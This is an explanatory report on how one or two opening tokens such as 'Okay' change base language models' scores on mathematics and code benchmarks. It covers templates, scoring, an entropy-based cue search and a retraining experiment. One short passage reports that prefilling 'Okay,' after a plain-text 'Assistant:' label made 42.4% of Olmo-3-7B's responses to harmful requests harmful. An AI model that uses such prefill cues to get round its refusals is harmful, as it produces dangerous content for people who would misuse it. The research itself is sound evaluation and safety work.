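# How the last token of a prompt changes a base language model's benchmark score, and how to test base models fairly

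## Base models, prompts and scores

Olmo-3-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, solves about 42% of the problems in MATH-500, a test of competition mathematics, when it continues a standard prompt. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same weights solve about 78% when two tokens are added to the end of that prompt: a full stop with a blank line, then the word "Okay".

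A token is the unit that a language model reads and writes. It can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, or a run of spaces or line breaks. In Olmo's vocabulary, a full stop followed by two line breaks is a single token, which is why the addition above counts as two. The model takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) writes this as P(xₙ | x₀, …, xₙ₋₁). To produce text, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The program stops at an end-of-text token, at a string the evaluator has chosen, or at a length limit.

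A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token of text. This training now happens in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three for the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo base models: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mid-training on another 100 billion, and a shorter stage on long documents. Mid-training continues pretraining on a smaller, selected mixture, here weighted towards code, mathematics and question answering. The designers deliberately included instruction data and "thinking traces" (reasoning written out at length before an answer). So a modern base model has usually been trained on a good deal of text that looks like a worked solution, even though it has not yet been trained to hold a conversation.

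A tuned model is a base model that has been trained further by chat tuning, reinforcement learning or both. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model samples answers, a program checks them, and an update makes the successful ones more probable. Olmo 3 Think, which writes long reasoning first, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which replies briefly, were both trained with supervised examples, preference data and reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 RL-Zero was trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone, so it is the best suited of the three to comparison with the base model.

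### What the model receives

A benchmark supplies questions, and an evaluator has to turn each one into a prompt. The fixed text and special tokens around the question are the template. Wang and colleagues used three plain-text templates:

- One puts "Problem:" before the question, follows it with a request to reason step by step and box the final answer, and ends with "Solution:".
- Another, which the Allen Institute used when it trained RL-Zero, asks for a last line that begins with "Answer:".
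- The third is a few-shot template, in which four solved problems come before the new one.

Few-shot prompting dates from the period when people used language models as a clever autocomplete, giving them several examples and then an unfinished phrase (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). The examples show the model what kind of text comes next without any instruction. A zero-shot template has no examples. Chat-tuned models normally get a chat template, whose special tokens mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins.

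A base model continuing plain text has no such mark. The evaluator's program records where the prompt ends and the response begins, but the model receives both as a single sequence of tokens. The RL-Zero template illustrates this because its final sentence, *Remember to put your answer on its own line after "Answer:"*, has no full stop, apparently by mistake. Olmo-3-7B's most probable next token is a full stop with one line break (probability 0.38, averaged over 30 training problems), followed by a full stop with a blank line (0.24) and "and" (0.15). Less probable tokens include "in", "but" and "without". The model first finishes the evaluator's sentence, and sometimes it adds to the instructions.

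A base model therefore processes a prompt suffix and the opening of a response in the same way, although evaluators tend to classify them separately. A prompt suffix is whatever the evaluator places after the question and before the model begins to write, from one token to a sentence. An opening is the first one or two tokens of a response, whether the model generated them or the evaluator supplied them. If the evaluator appends "Okay" to the prompt or records it as the first word of the response, the model computes the same probabilities for what follows, provided the tokens are the same. Joining two strings before converting them to tokens can divide the text differently, and a trailing space is enough to cause this. Any remaining difference is in how the evaluator records and scores the text, for example whether the program that marks the answer receives the supplied words. The equivalence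 fails with a chat template, because words added to the user's turn and words placed after the marker for the model's turn make different sequences.

Prefilling means supplying the opening of a response and letting the model write the rest. A cue is an opening the evaluator supplies because it changes what the model writes next. Looking for a good cue is one form of elicitation, which means trying to get a model to show an ability it has.

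### Two ways of scoring

One way to score a model never lets it write anything. The evaluator takes each candidate answer y, computes its probability given the prompt x, and counts the most probable candidate as the model's choice. For an answer of several tokens the log-probability is a sum over them:

log P(y | x) = log P(y₀ | x) + log P(y₁ | x, y₀) + …

A single run of the model over the prompt and answer together gives every term. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways to score multiple-choice tests. Symbol scoring shows the question with all its options and compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. Hybrid scoring uses the same prompt but compares the probabilities of the options' full text, adjusted for length. Cloze scoring pairs the question with one option at a time, without showing the others, and also compares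 length-adjusted probabilities.

The comparison is only among the candidates, so it yields a choice even when the model puts nearly all its probability on some other continuation. This suits base models that have not learned to answer in a set form, but the result still depends on the format. Biderman and colleagues scored GPT-NeoX-20B, an older base model, on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with mostly four options. It got 72.4% with cloze scoring and 26.5%, about chance, when the comparison was between letters. On the harder ARC-Challenge questions, Mistral-7B did better with letters, scoring 72.4% compared with 50.1% for cloze scoring, so no single format would have been fair to both models.

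The other way is to let the model write a response and then grade the text. The grading program, or grader, has to find the final answer before judging it. For mathematics under the RL-Zero template, Wang and colleagues' grader took the last line beginning with "Answer:". If there was none, it took the last boxed expression, and failing that, any text following "Final answer". A separate program then tested whether the result was mathematically equivalent to the reference answer. If any step failed, the response counted as wrong. Since sampled responses differ from one run to the next, the usual measure is pass@1, the probability that one sampled response is correct. In their main tests, Wang and colleagues estimated it from 32 responses per problem, each up to 31,744 tokens long.

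Written answers take far more computation to collect. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) counts one model step for a fixed answer, one per candidate for multiple choice, and one per generated token for free text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that, partly because of format, probability scoring is more common for models fresh from pretraining, while marking written answers is standard after tuning. Published scores for a base model and a tuned model can therefore come from different procedures, even on the same benchmark.

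Four benchmarks come up repeatedly:

- MATH-500 has 500 test problems from MATH, a collection that *Broken Tokens?* (2025) places at competition level.
- GSM8K tests grade-school arithmetic in word problems; the test set has 1,319.
- AIME is a hard American invitational competition for school students, with 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth more than three percentage points.
- MMLU tests knowledge across 57 subjects with 14,042 four-option questions.

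Most of the effects in this report concern written answers, because the first token the model samples in such an answer becomes part of the input for every later token.

### Accuracy as a sum over openings

Let x be the prompt, c the opening and y the continuation, meaning the rest of the response. The probability of the whole response splits in two:

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) p(y | x, c)

This is the ordinary chain rule of probability. The first factor is how often the model begins with c. The second describes what it writes once c is in place. Now let r(x, c, y) be 1 if the grader marks the response correct and 0 if it does not. Accuracy on the problem is the average of r over everything the model might write:

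Acc(x) = Σ_c Σ_y p(c | x) p(y | x, c) r(x, c, y)

The factor p(c | x) does not depend on y, so it comes out of the inner sum. What remains inside is the accuracy of responses that begin with c:

Acc(x) = Σ_c p(c | x) Acc(x, c)

Every possible response must begin with exactly one of the openings in the sum. The set of all possible first tokens meets this condition. Averaging the sum over the problems gives the benchmark score.

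In the formula, a score is the average of the model's accuracy after each possible opening, weighted by how likely the model is to begin with that opening. Suppose a model has only two openings. It is right 20% of the time after a bare "Answer" and 80% of the time after the start of a worked solution.

| Prompt | Begins with a bare answer | Begins a worked solution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 20% | 32% |
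| With a suffix that favours worked solutions | 30% | 70% | 62% |
| With the worked opening supplied | 0% | 100% | 80% |

The score more than doubles from the first row to the last, even though the model's behavior after either opening does not change. If those two accuracies stay fixed, the score cannot exceed the larger one, 80%, because it is an average of the two. From the 32% score alone, a reader could not tell whether the model usually fails at the mathematics or usually fails to start it.

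Real responses divide in much the same way. Wang and colleagues sorted 2,000 responses that Olmo-3-7B gave to MATH-500 with no cue. Of these, 29% began with a full stop and a blank line, and 71.6% of those were correct. Another 56% began with a full stop and a single line break, and 24.8% of those were correct. The remaining 15% began differently, and 45.6% of those were correct. Weighting each group's accuracy by its share of responses gives 0.29 × 71.6 + 0.56 × 24.8 + 0.15 × 45.6, or about 41.5%, which is the model's score in that run.

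Easier problems do not account for the blank line's advantage. For a single problem, p(y | x, c) is the same whether the model drew the opening c or the evaluator supplied it. Across a benchmark, however, each group's accuracy also depends on which problems fall into it, so the blank line could score higher because it appears on easier ones. Supplying the same opening on all 500 problems removes this difference. Accuracy was then 76.6% with the blank line and 26.2% with the single line break, both close to the figures for responses that began that way unprompted.

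The weights also depend on how the evaluator samples. Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which raises each probability to the power 1/0.6 and rescales, favouring tokens that were already likely. The single line break is about 1.6 times as probable as the blank line in the model's raw output. This ratio should rise to about 2.1 at a temperature of 0.6, and it was 1.9 among the sampled responses. Changing the temperature can therefore shift a base model's score just by changing how often each opening is sampled.

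A longer suffix may change more than the weights p(c | x). An added instruction stays in the model's input throughout, so it can also change p(y | x, c), and we can't tell from a higher score alone which of the two changed. Even a single token can affect text well past the sentence it starts. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) took reasoning traces from tuned models, replaced only the first token, kept the next 199, and had the model continue from there. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, changing an opening such as "Okay" to "To" cut the average remaining reasoning from 1,461 tokens to 419, while accuracy fell from 88.6% to 86.3%. The experiment concerns reasoning length in tuned models, and base-model accuracy may behave differently. But it does show that c can influence y directly, and not only through the words that immediately follow c.

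The two factors can be measured separately by having one model begin a response and another finish it. Wang and colleagues did this on MATH-500 with Olmo-3-7B and a reinforcement-trained version of it, switching models two tokens after the first blank line. On its own, the base model scored 41.7%, and the trained model scored 75.1%. The score was 77.7% when the base model continued the trained model's openings and 43.7% when the trained model continued the base model's. On this template, nearly all of the gap between the two models came from p(c | x).

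## One or two tokens after the question that raise mathematics scores

Wang and colleagues examined 2,000 responses that Olmo-3-7B wrote to MATH-500 questions without a cue. Half of the correct responses began with the same token, a full stop followed by a blank line, compared with only 14% of the incorrect ones. This pattern led them to test what happens when the evaluator supplies the opening.

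These percentages agree with the shares given earlier. Overall, 41.5% of responses were right and 58.5% were wrong. Since 50% of the right responses and 14% of the wrong ones began with a blank line, about 29% of all responses did (0.50 × 41.5 + 0.14 × 58.5). These figures imply that about 72% of the responses that began with a blank line were right, compared with about 29% of the rest.

The prefilled scores given earlier showed that easier problems do not explain this gap, and the uncued responses support the same conclusion. On 340 of the 500 problems, some of the four sampled responses began with the blank line and some did not, and those that did were right 47 percentage points more often. Wang and colleagues call this comparison observational. That seems too modest, because both kinds of response came from the same prompt and only the random draw of the first token separated them. The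 comparison does have three limits that prefilling avoids. It leaves out the other 160 problems, on which either all four responses began with the blank line or none did. It can't show whether the blank line or "Okay" matters, because the model followed the blank line with "Okay" 95% of the time. It also can't test openings that the model never chooses.

### Searching for a cue without reference answers

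The search for a cue needs questions but no answer key. It uses 30 problems from the MATH training set and has four steps:

1. Beam search proposes openings. From the end of the prompt, the program extends each partial opening by one token, keeps the 20 most probable, and stops at two tokens. The ranking uses p(c | x) averaged over the 30 problems.
2. The model writes 16 continuations of each opening for each problem, up to 16,384 tokens long, and the grader extracts the final answers.
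3. The program discards an opening if its rate of missing answers is more than ten percentage points above the rate with no cue.
4. From the rest, it selects the opening whose answers agree most.

That comes to 20 × 30 × 16, or 9,600, responses for each combination of model and template. Shannon entropy measures the agreement. Let p̂_c(a | x) be the share of the 16 responses to problem x that end in answer a, with all missing answers counted together as one answer. The entropy for that problem, in bits, is

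H(p̂_c(· | x)) = − Σ_a p̂_c(a | x) log₂ p̂_c(a | x)

and the search selects the opening with the lowest average over the set D of 30 problems, from the candidates C that survive the third step:

c* = argmin_{c ∈ C} (1/|D|) Σ_{x ∈ D} H(p̂_c(· | x))

Sixteen identical answers have an entropy of 0 bits, an even split between two answers has 1 bit, and sixteen different answers have the maximum of 4 bits. The method relies on wrong answers varying more than right ones, which is plausible for competition mathematics because each problem has one correct answer and many possible wrong ones.

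For Olmo-3-7B under the RL-Zero template, the average entropy was 1.46 bits with no cue. It fell to 0.62 with a blank line alone and to 0.44 with a blank line followed by "Okay", the lowest of the 20 candidates. It rose to 1.57 with a single line break and to 2.45 with a blank line followed by "Answer".

Wang and colleagues then compared the selected cue with a much larger set of openings. They paired each of the 50 most probable first tokens with its ten most probable successors and ran all 500 openings on MATH-500. The best scored 78.4%, and the selected cue came eighth with 77.3%. The openings above it were variants of "Alright" or strings of formatting tokens. Some of the 1.1-point gap may be luck, since the highest of 500 noisy scores tends to be an overestimate.

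Agreement among a model's answers doesn't guarantee accuracy. A line break followed by "Problem" had the fifth-lowest entropy, 0.80 bits, but an accuracy of only 6.3% on MATH-500. In one such response, the model restated the question and listed steps but never computed the answer. Missing answers all count as the same answer, so a model that often gives no answer can look consistent. This may explain why the end-of-text token was the lowest-entropy candidate for Llama-3.1-8B, an older base model from Meta.

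The search also misses good openings that the model rarely writes. Directly after the RL-Zero prompt, "Okay" ranks 542nd on average among Olmo-3-7B's possible next tokens, with a probability of about 1 in 77,000. It never appeared in the 2,000 uncued responses, but it works well when supplied. Missing "Okay" had a larger effect on SmolLM3-3B, a small open base model. Most of the reasoning traces in its training data begin with "Okay", but the word follows a special marker rather than a blank line, so it was not among the search's candidates, and the search selected "The". On MATH-500 that made little difference (51% with "The", 47% with "Okay"). On programming problems, "The" raised accuracy from 17.2% to 21.8%, while "Okay" raised it to 45.8%.

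### Results on five benchmarks

The main comparison used two base models. Olmo-3-7B used the RL-Zero template, and its cue was the blank line followed by "Okay". Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, used the boxed template, which ends with "Solution:", and its cue was "Alright" followed by a comma. Each model's cue was the same for every problem on every benchmark. Both models used the sampling settings given earlier, with 32 responses per problem, and sampled each token only from the most probable tokens that together held 95% of the probability.

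The AMC 23 benchmark has 40 problems from a 2023 American school competition. The HumanEval benchmark has 164 programming tasks, and a response counts as correct if its code passes all the tests.

| Benchmark | Olmo-3-7B, no cue | Olmo-3-7B, with cue | Qwen3-14B, no cue | Qwen3-14B, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 72.2% | 86.6% |
| GSM8K | 45.1% | 85.9% | 84.4% | 94.7% |
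| AMC 23 | 30.9% | 59.5% | 46.1% | 72.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 10.1% | 30.0% |
| HumanEval | 50.2% | 69.8% | 86.3% | 82.6% |

The gains in mathematics are far larger than the sampling noise. On MATH-500, the standard deviation across single passes through the benchmark was 2.2 points for Olmo-3-7B without the cue and 1.5 points with it, and each figure in the table averages 32 passes. The Olmo-3-7B cue also helped on code, although the search for it used only mathematics.

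Wang and colleagues describe Qwen3-14B's code score as comparable with and without the cue, but it was 3.7 points lower with the cue. The standard deviations were 2.1 and 2.6 points per pass, so the standard error of a 32-pass average is under half a point, and sampling noise is unlikely to explain the drop. "Alright," probably does some harm on these 164 tasks. Under the RL-Zero template, where the search chose a blank line and "To" as the cue, the same model's code score rose from 83.1% to 87.4%.

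Allowing more attempts per problem narrows the gap between Olmo-3-7B's scores with and without the cue. Pass@16 is the probability that at least one of 16 sampled responses is correct. On MATH-500, the model's pass@16 was 94.0% without the cue and 95.4% with it. The model could therefore solve nearly every problem at least once in 16 attempts without the cue, and the cue mainly made correct responses more frequent. On AIME 2024, the cue raised Qwen3-14B's pass@16 from 37.9% to 61.5%, so it helped the model solve problems that 16 attempts without the cue often failed to solve.

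The next table gives MATH-500 scores for the other combinations of model and template. The search found no opening for SmolLM3 under the boxed template, so Wang and colleagues used the one from the RL-Zero template.

| Model | Template | Cue | No cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | Boxed | Blank line, "Okay" | 35.2% | 73.6% |
| Olmo-3-32B | RL-Zero | Blank line, "Okay" | 69.8% | 85.2% |
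| Olmo-3-32B | Boxed | Blank line | 46.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Zero | Line break, "To" | 43.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Boxed | "To determine" | 54.9% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | RL-Zero | Blank line, "To" | 55.3% | 71.6% |
| SmolLM3-3B | RL-Zero | Blank line, "The" | 19.3% | 50.6% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Boxed | Blank line, "The" | 20.9% | 41.7% |

The two Olmo-3-32B rows show a problem with picking a template by its uncued score. The RL-Zero template scores 24 points higher than the boxed template without a cue, but six points lower with one.

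Cues can also raise scores when the prompt includes worked examples. Under the few-shot template, which puts four solved problems before the new one, Olmo-3-7B scored 38.8% without a cue and 67.5% with its cue. Qwen3-14B rose from 52.3% to 83.0%, but SmolLM3 barely changed, from 38.0% to 38.2%. Cues added little for Olmo models that were already chat-tuned and used their own chat template. The Instruct version rose from 92.1% to 93.7%, and the Think version stayed at about 96%.

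### One token or two

The full cue for Olmo-3-7B has two tokens, but one of them alone produces most of the gain. Wang and colleagues tested the tokens separately, with four responses per problem under the RL-Zero template.

| Supplied opening | Tokens | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.5% |
| Full stop and single line break | 1 | 26.2% |
| Full stop and blank line | 1 | 76.6% |
| "Okay" directly after the prompt | 1 | 74.9% |
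| Full stop and single line break, "Okay" | 2 | 70.6% |
| Full stop and blank line, "Okay" | 2 | 76.9% |

Adding "Okay" after the blank line raises the score by a further 0.3 points, which is within the noise, because the model usually writes that word there anyway. "Okay" was its most probable next token on all 100 training problems the researchers examined, with an average probability of 0.56. Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 favours the most probable token, which is how "Okay" can begin 95% of sampled responses.

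The blank line has little effect when a word other than "Okay" follows it. Accuracy was 56.7% with "To" and 17.2% with "Answer". "Okay" works after a blank line, a single line break, or neither. The blank line alone seems to help because it makes "Okay" likely, and the single line break hurts because it makes worse words likely. In uncued responses, after a single line break, the model continued with "Answer" 29% of the time and was right in 14% of those cases. It continued with "Problem" 24% of the time and was right in 1% of those cases.

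In one test problem, two-thirds of a school's students, 834 in all, take music, and the task is to find how many students attend the school. With "Answer" after the question, the model wrote only five tokens and gave the wrong answer, 1002. With "Okay", it wrote 335 tokens, restated the relation between the two numbers and reached the right answer, 1251.

"To" and "Okay" both lead to worked solutions, but the "To" responses read like a textbook and had a median length of 368 tokens. The "Okay" responses had a median length of 1,488 tokens and contained many second thoughts. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 97% of them, compared with 5% of the "To" responses.

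The two forms of "Okay" are interchangeable for mathematics but not for harmful requests. Wang and colleagues also gave Olmo-3-7B harmful requests in a plain-text format with "User:" and "Assistant:" labels. When the response began with a space, "Okay" and a comma, 42.4% of responses were harmful, compared with 0.2% when a full stop and blank line replaced the space before "Okay".

In a further test, the researchers left the prompt unchanged and edited one weight matrix in the model's last layer so that the base model began with the cue on its own about 95% of the time. They chose the edit to disturb the layer's output on ordinary text as little as possible, and the model's ability to predict web text barely changed. Accuracy came close to the prefilled score in both Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B. In the earlier formula, this means that increasing p(c | x) was enough to raise the score.

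### The missing full stop in the prompt

The missing full stop at the end of the RL-Zero template affects the 42% baseline. The template was presumably meant to finish its last sentence, but it leaves that to the model. A single token both ends the sentence and sets whether one line break or two follows, a choice that changes accuracy by about 50 points. About 22% of the first-token probability (arithmetic from the search results) goes to words such as "and", "in" and "but" or to an opening bracket, all of which extend the instructions and delay the solution.

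The cue does more than repair a typing error, because the baseline score can be low even when the prompt isn't missing a full stop. The boxed template ends cleanly with "Solution:", and the model's most likely first tokens after it are ordinary ones such as "The", "We" and "Let". The blank line has a probability of only 0.057 there. Without the cue, Olmo-3-7B still scored 35.2% on this template, which is lower than with the unfinished sentence. The cue raised the score to 73.6%.

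How much the typo lowers the score under the RL-Zero template is unknown, because no reported variant adds only the full stop and leaves the model to generate the line breaks. The cue under this template includes the full stop, so part of the 36-point gain could come from fixing the typo.

### Random tokens, longer openings and later paragraphs

Wang and colleagues tested whether any unusual opening would stop Olmo-3-7B from writing bare answers by giving it ten random openings. Five were pairs of tokens drawn from the whole vocabulary, and accuracy after them ranged from 27.0% to 42.3%, compared with 41.5% for no cue. The other five put one random token after the blank line, and accuracy ranged from 33.3% to 47.1%. A random word such as "corner" or "loud" cancelled most of the blank line's benefit, which again suggests that the blank line helps because of the word that normally follows it.

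To test whether a longer opening would work better than the cue alone, the researchers extended the cue one token at a time, always adding the model's most probable next token. Accuracy stayed about the same through "Okay, so I need to find the". It fell after that, when the opening began to name things specific to one kind of problem.

Explicit advice helped less than the cue. GEPA, a program that optimises prompts, had more information than the cue search because a second language model proposed openings for it and saw which answers were correct. For Olmo-3-7B, it produced a nine-token opening about analysing the problem carefully. This opening scored 67.0% on MATH-500, against 77.9% for the two-token cue, and 9.3% on AIME 2024, against 12.0% with no cue. For Qwen3-14B, it produced 64 tokens about careful and structured work, which scored 79.3%, against 86.6% for "Alright,". The comparison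 covers only one GEPA run per model, and the Olmo opening ended in a space, which may have disturbed the next token. Still, describing good reasoning in the opening is evidently not the best way to get it from a base model.

The effect of "Okay" also depends on where it appears. Wang and colleagues inserted the word at the start of one of the first six paragraphs of Olmo-3-7B's responses. Accuracy was 69–71% when it opened the first or second paragraph, 23–30% when it opened any of the next four, and 38% with no insertion. At every position, the word briefly made the model's internal activations resemble those produced by reasoning traces from the training data, but the resemblance lasted through the next 128 tokens only in the first two paragraphs. One plausible reason is that the response is already established as another kind of text by the third paragraph, and "Okay" then interrupts it.

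### Longer answers and extra computation

Cued responses are longer. On MATH-500, the average response from Olmo-3-7B grew from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so the cue might help just by giving the model more computation.

A typical solution is shorter than those averages, because about 12% of uncued responses and 16% of cued ones ran to the limit of 31,744 tokens. Removing them leaves calculated averages of roughly 1,100 and 1,900 tokens, closer to the medians of 740 and 1,488. Cued solutions are still nearly twice as long as uncued ones.

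Length alone doesn't produce accuracy. All ten random openings also made responses longer on average. The opening with the longest responses, which averaged 11,540 tokens, had an accuracy of 33.3%. Wang and colleagues also cut responses off at the same number of tokens and graded what was left. Responses with the cue were more accurate at limits of 1,000 tokens and above.

This test rules out that cued responses score higher only because they are allowed more tokens. It doesn't equalise the computation the model uses, because a five-token answer stays five tokens long under any limit. Writing out the working is surely part of why "Okay" helps, because the model needs the intermediate results in its text and the cue makes it likely to write them.

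A model can also score higher without the cue if it answers each problem several times and the most common answer is graded. On MATH-500, Olmo-3-7B needed nine uncued responses to match the accuracy of a single cued one, and used 6.7 times as many tokens. Qwen3-14B needed 18 responses and 8.7 times as many tokens.

Another version of the computation argument is that the added tokens themselves help, even if they mean nothing. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, passes each token through the same fixed stack of layers, so extra tokens before the answer give it more positions at which to compute in parallel. Researchers have tested this by putting meaningless "filler tokens", such as a count from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer and allowing no written reasoning.

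Filler mostly did not help models released before 2024. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing from it, and GPT-4 improved on only some tasks. Newer models do benefit from filler. Claude Opus 4.5, a tuned model, solved 45% of 907 fairly easy competition problems when it had to answer at once, and 51% with a count to 300 before the answer. Rows of dots, dummy Latin text and several repetitions of the question worked about as well. Changing how the prompt described the filler made almost no difference, which is evidence against the filler working merely as a hint.

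Filler does raise scores in some models, but its effect doesn't look like that of a cue. Hundreds of filler tokens are needed to gain six points, and their content hardly matters, whereas a single cue token can add 35 points and its content is decisive. The clearest evidence comes from two single tokens in Olmo's vocabulary, a full stop with one line break and a full stop with two. Each gives the model one extra position, but one lowers accuracy to 26% and the other raises it to 77%.

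Studies of tuned reasoning models also show that a much longer solution can be only slightly more accurate. Liu and colleagues, who used models that had learned to imitate the long solutions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, also ran their first-token swap in the other direction. When they changed an opening typical of short reasoning to "Okay" in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the remaining reasoning on GSM8K grew from 48 tokens to 510, while accuracy rose only from 74.1% to 75.4%. In these models, the opening mostly affects the length of the solution. It matters more for a base model, because one of the base model's likely openings leads to no solution at all.

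The same experiments partly explain how one token can affect the output hundreds of tokens later. Changing the first token altered the model's predictions mainly at a small share of later positions, where the model also paid more attention to the first token. When Liu and colleagues blocked that attention, the difference in length between responses starting with "First" and "Okay" shrank by 51% to 96%. Nobody in these studies ran the same test on a base model with a cue, so this mechanism is only a possible explanation there.

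### Models and tasks that cues do not help

Adding an opening failed most clearly with Llama-3.1-8B. Under the RL-Zero template, 94% of the model's responses contained no answer that the grader could extract, and its accuracy was 0.5%. The best opening that Wang and colleagues tried raised that to 2.0%. Under the few-shot template, the model scored 18.7% without an opening and between 15.3% and 16.8% with each of the three openings tested.

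A cue may still exist for the model, because the search looks only at openings that are already likely, and its entropy measure is least reliable when most answers are missing. But the model's few-shot score suggests it may have less ability for a cue to bring out. Wang and colleagues think the difference could come from the training text. Olmo and SmolLM3 were both trained on many synthetic reasoning traces with similar openings, and when the researchers edited those openings in the training data, other words became cues.

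A model may also need no cue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose pretraining had continued on mathematical text, already wrote solutions unprompted and scored 63.3% under the RL-Zero template. The best openings added two or three points. The blank line and "Okay", which nearly doubled Olmo-3-7B's score, lowered Qwen's by about three points, and by 12 under the few-shot template. Giving every base model the same "Okay" would therefore raise some models' scores and lower others.

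Factual questions work differently from mathematics problems. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (*On the Tip of the Tongue*, 2026) asked 16 instruction-tuned models, from 270 million to 72 billion parameters, trivia and other factual questions without access to any documents. They then supplied the first token of the correct answer and let the model finish. When the correct answer was at least two tokens long, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. It worked best when the model had already ranked the correct token highly, fixing about two-thirds of errors when that token was the model's second to fifth choice and less than a third when it ranked below the top thousand.

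The content of the opening matters here for a different reason, because the first token of an answer reveals part of that answer. "Okay" reveals nothing about the answer and is the same for all 500 MATH-500 problems. A random first token lowered factual accuracy in every model. In checks on Llama-3.1, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy, while a generic phrase that introduces an answer left it unchanged.

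This may be because a model can work out a sum as it writes, but either recalls a name or doesn't. The evidence is limited, because the generic phrase in that test led straight to an answer without inviting reasoning, and the models were tuned ones with chat templates. Sok and colleagues also found that the models could solve most of the cue-corrected errors without a cue when they reasoned at length before answering. An opening that starts a base model reasoning might therefore help with some factual questions too, but neither group tested one.

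## How training text gives a token its effect

A base model learns from its training text which tokens tend to follow which. If a token regularly opens one kind of document, starting a response with that token should make the model continue with that kind of document. The designers of CTRL, a 2019 language model, deliberately put labels such as "Wikipedia" at the front of training documents, and the labels then influenced what kind of text the model wrote. Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary openings such as "Okay" can gain a similar effect from training text without anyone planning it.

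Bayes' rule makes the idea more exact. Let d be a kind of document, such as a long worked solution or a one-line answer. After the prompt x and the opening c, the probability that the text is of kind d is

p(d | x, c) = p(c | x, d) p(d | x) / Σ_k p(c | x, k) p(k | x)

where the sum runs over every kind k. Nobody has shown that a language model carries out this calculation, but a model that predicts text well should behave roughly as if it did.

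Olmo-3-7B's mid-training text contains many synthetic reasoning traces, which other language models wrote. Ettinger and colleagues list five sources of these traces, which together make up about 6.5% of the 100 billion mid-training tokens. Wang and colleagues found that 83% of the 148,607 traces they checked begin with "Okay".

This figure gives p(c | x, d) for only one kind of document, but the effect of "Okay" as a cue also depends on how often other documents begin with it. Suppose a tenth of the texts that could follow a mathematics question are reasoning traces. If "Okay" opens 83% of the traces and 1% of the other texts, the probability that a text beginning with "Okay" is a trace is 0.083 / (0.083 + 0.009), or about 90%. If "Okay" also opened 83% of the other texts, the probability would stay at 10%.

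A word's frequency in the traces also isn't enough to predict its strength as a cue. "Alright" opens 6% of the traces and "Hmm" opens only 13 of the 148,607, but both worked about as well as "Okay" in a model that Wang and colleagues trained on a sample of this text. The words might work because people often use them before thinking aloud in ordinary English. To find out whether the training text is responsible, one has to change it and retrain the model.

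### Replacing "okay" with "chicken"

Wang and colleagues did this with a 10-billion-token sample of the mid-training mix, which the Allen Institute had released. They prepared three versions:

- The base mix kept the original text.
- The rename mix had "chicken" in place of "okay" wherever that word occurred, in every source and not only in the reasoning traces.
- The redirect mix started from the rename mix and gave "Okay" a new use. In a collection of short synthetic question-and-answer documents, "Okay," replaced the label "Question:" at the start of paragraphs.

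All three training runs started from the same checkpoint, the weights saved at the end of Olmo-3-7B's first pretraining stage. They used the same training recipe, document order and random seed, and each went through its mix once. The researchers then tested the three models on MATH-500 under the RL-Zero template, with 32 responses per problem and a limit of 7,168 tokens. In the table, each word follows a full stop and a blank line.

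| Supplied opening | Base mix | Rename mix | Redirect mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |
| "Alright" | 30.9% | 37.8% | 40.1% |
| "Hmm" | 30.4% | 37.5% | 40.2% |

These scores are far below the released model's, mainly because training was shorter. The lower token limit explains little of the gap, since the released model still scores 76.5% with its cue under that limit.

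Renaming raised accuracy with the "Chicken" cue from 2.4% to 37.2%, about one percentage point below the same model's accuracy with "Okay". On GSM8K, accuracy with "Chicken" rose from 2.2% to 60.6%. The responses also changed as the hypothesis predicts. When the problem was to factor ab + 5b + 2a + 10, the base-mix model continued "Chicken" with an invented problem about boxes of chicken nuggets. The rename-mix model followed the word with a comma, restated the given problem and solved it. The two mixes contained the same documents, so extra mathematics or leaked test questions cannot explain the change.

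The edits also raised the score without any cue, and the cause is unclear. The share of responses that opened with a solution grew from 31% on the base mix to 40% on the rename mix and 54% on the redirect mix. In the base-mix model, accuracy was 20% for responses that opened with a solution and 11% for the rest. If those accuracies had stayed the same, the larger shares would have raised the score to only 14.6% on the rename mix and 15.9% on the redirect mix. Most of the rise therefore came from better accuracy within the two groups, although each group covers many different openings.

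Because of this shift, comparing openings within one model is safer than comparing them across models. The base-mix model scored 11.4 points lower with "Chicken" than with no cue, while the rename-mix model scored 13.9 points higher. The rise in the uncued score can't explain that reversal.

The word kept its ordinary meaning elsewhere. When Wang and colleagues gave the models handwritten sentences to complete, the rename-mix model still treated a chicken as a bird or a food, both in definitions and when the word was the object of a sentence. But the word began deliberation after a blank line and at about half of the sentence openings inside paragraphs, which are positions where "Okay" stood before the edit. The model therefore learned an effect of the word in a particular position, which fits the condition on x in the formula.

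### Why "Okay" survived the renaming

"Okay" still worked as an opening in the rename-mix model, even though the mid-training text no longer contained the word. It scored 38.3%, the highest of the openings tested on that model.

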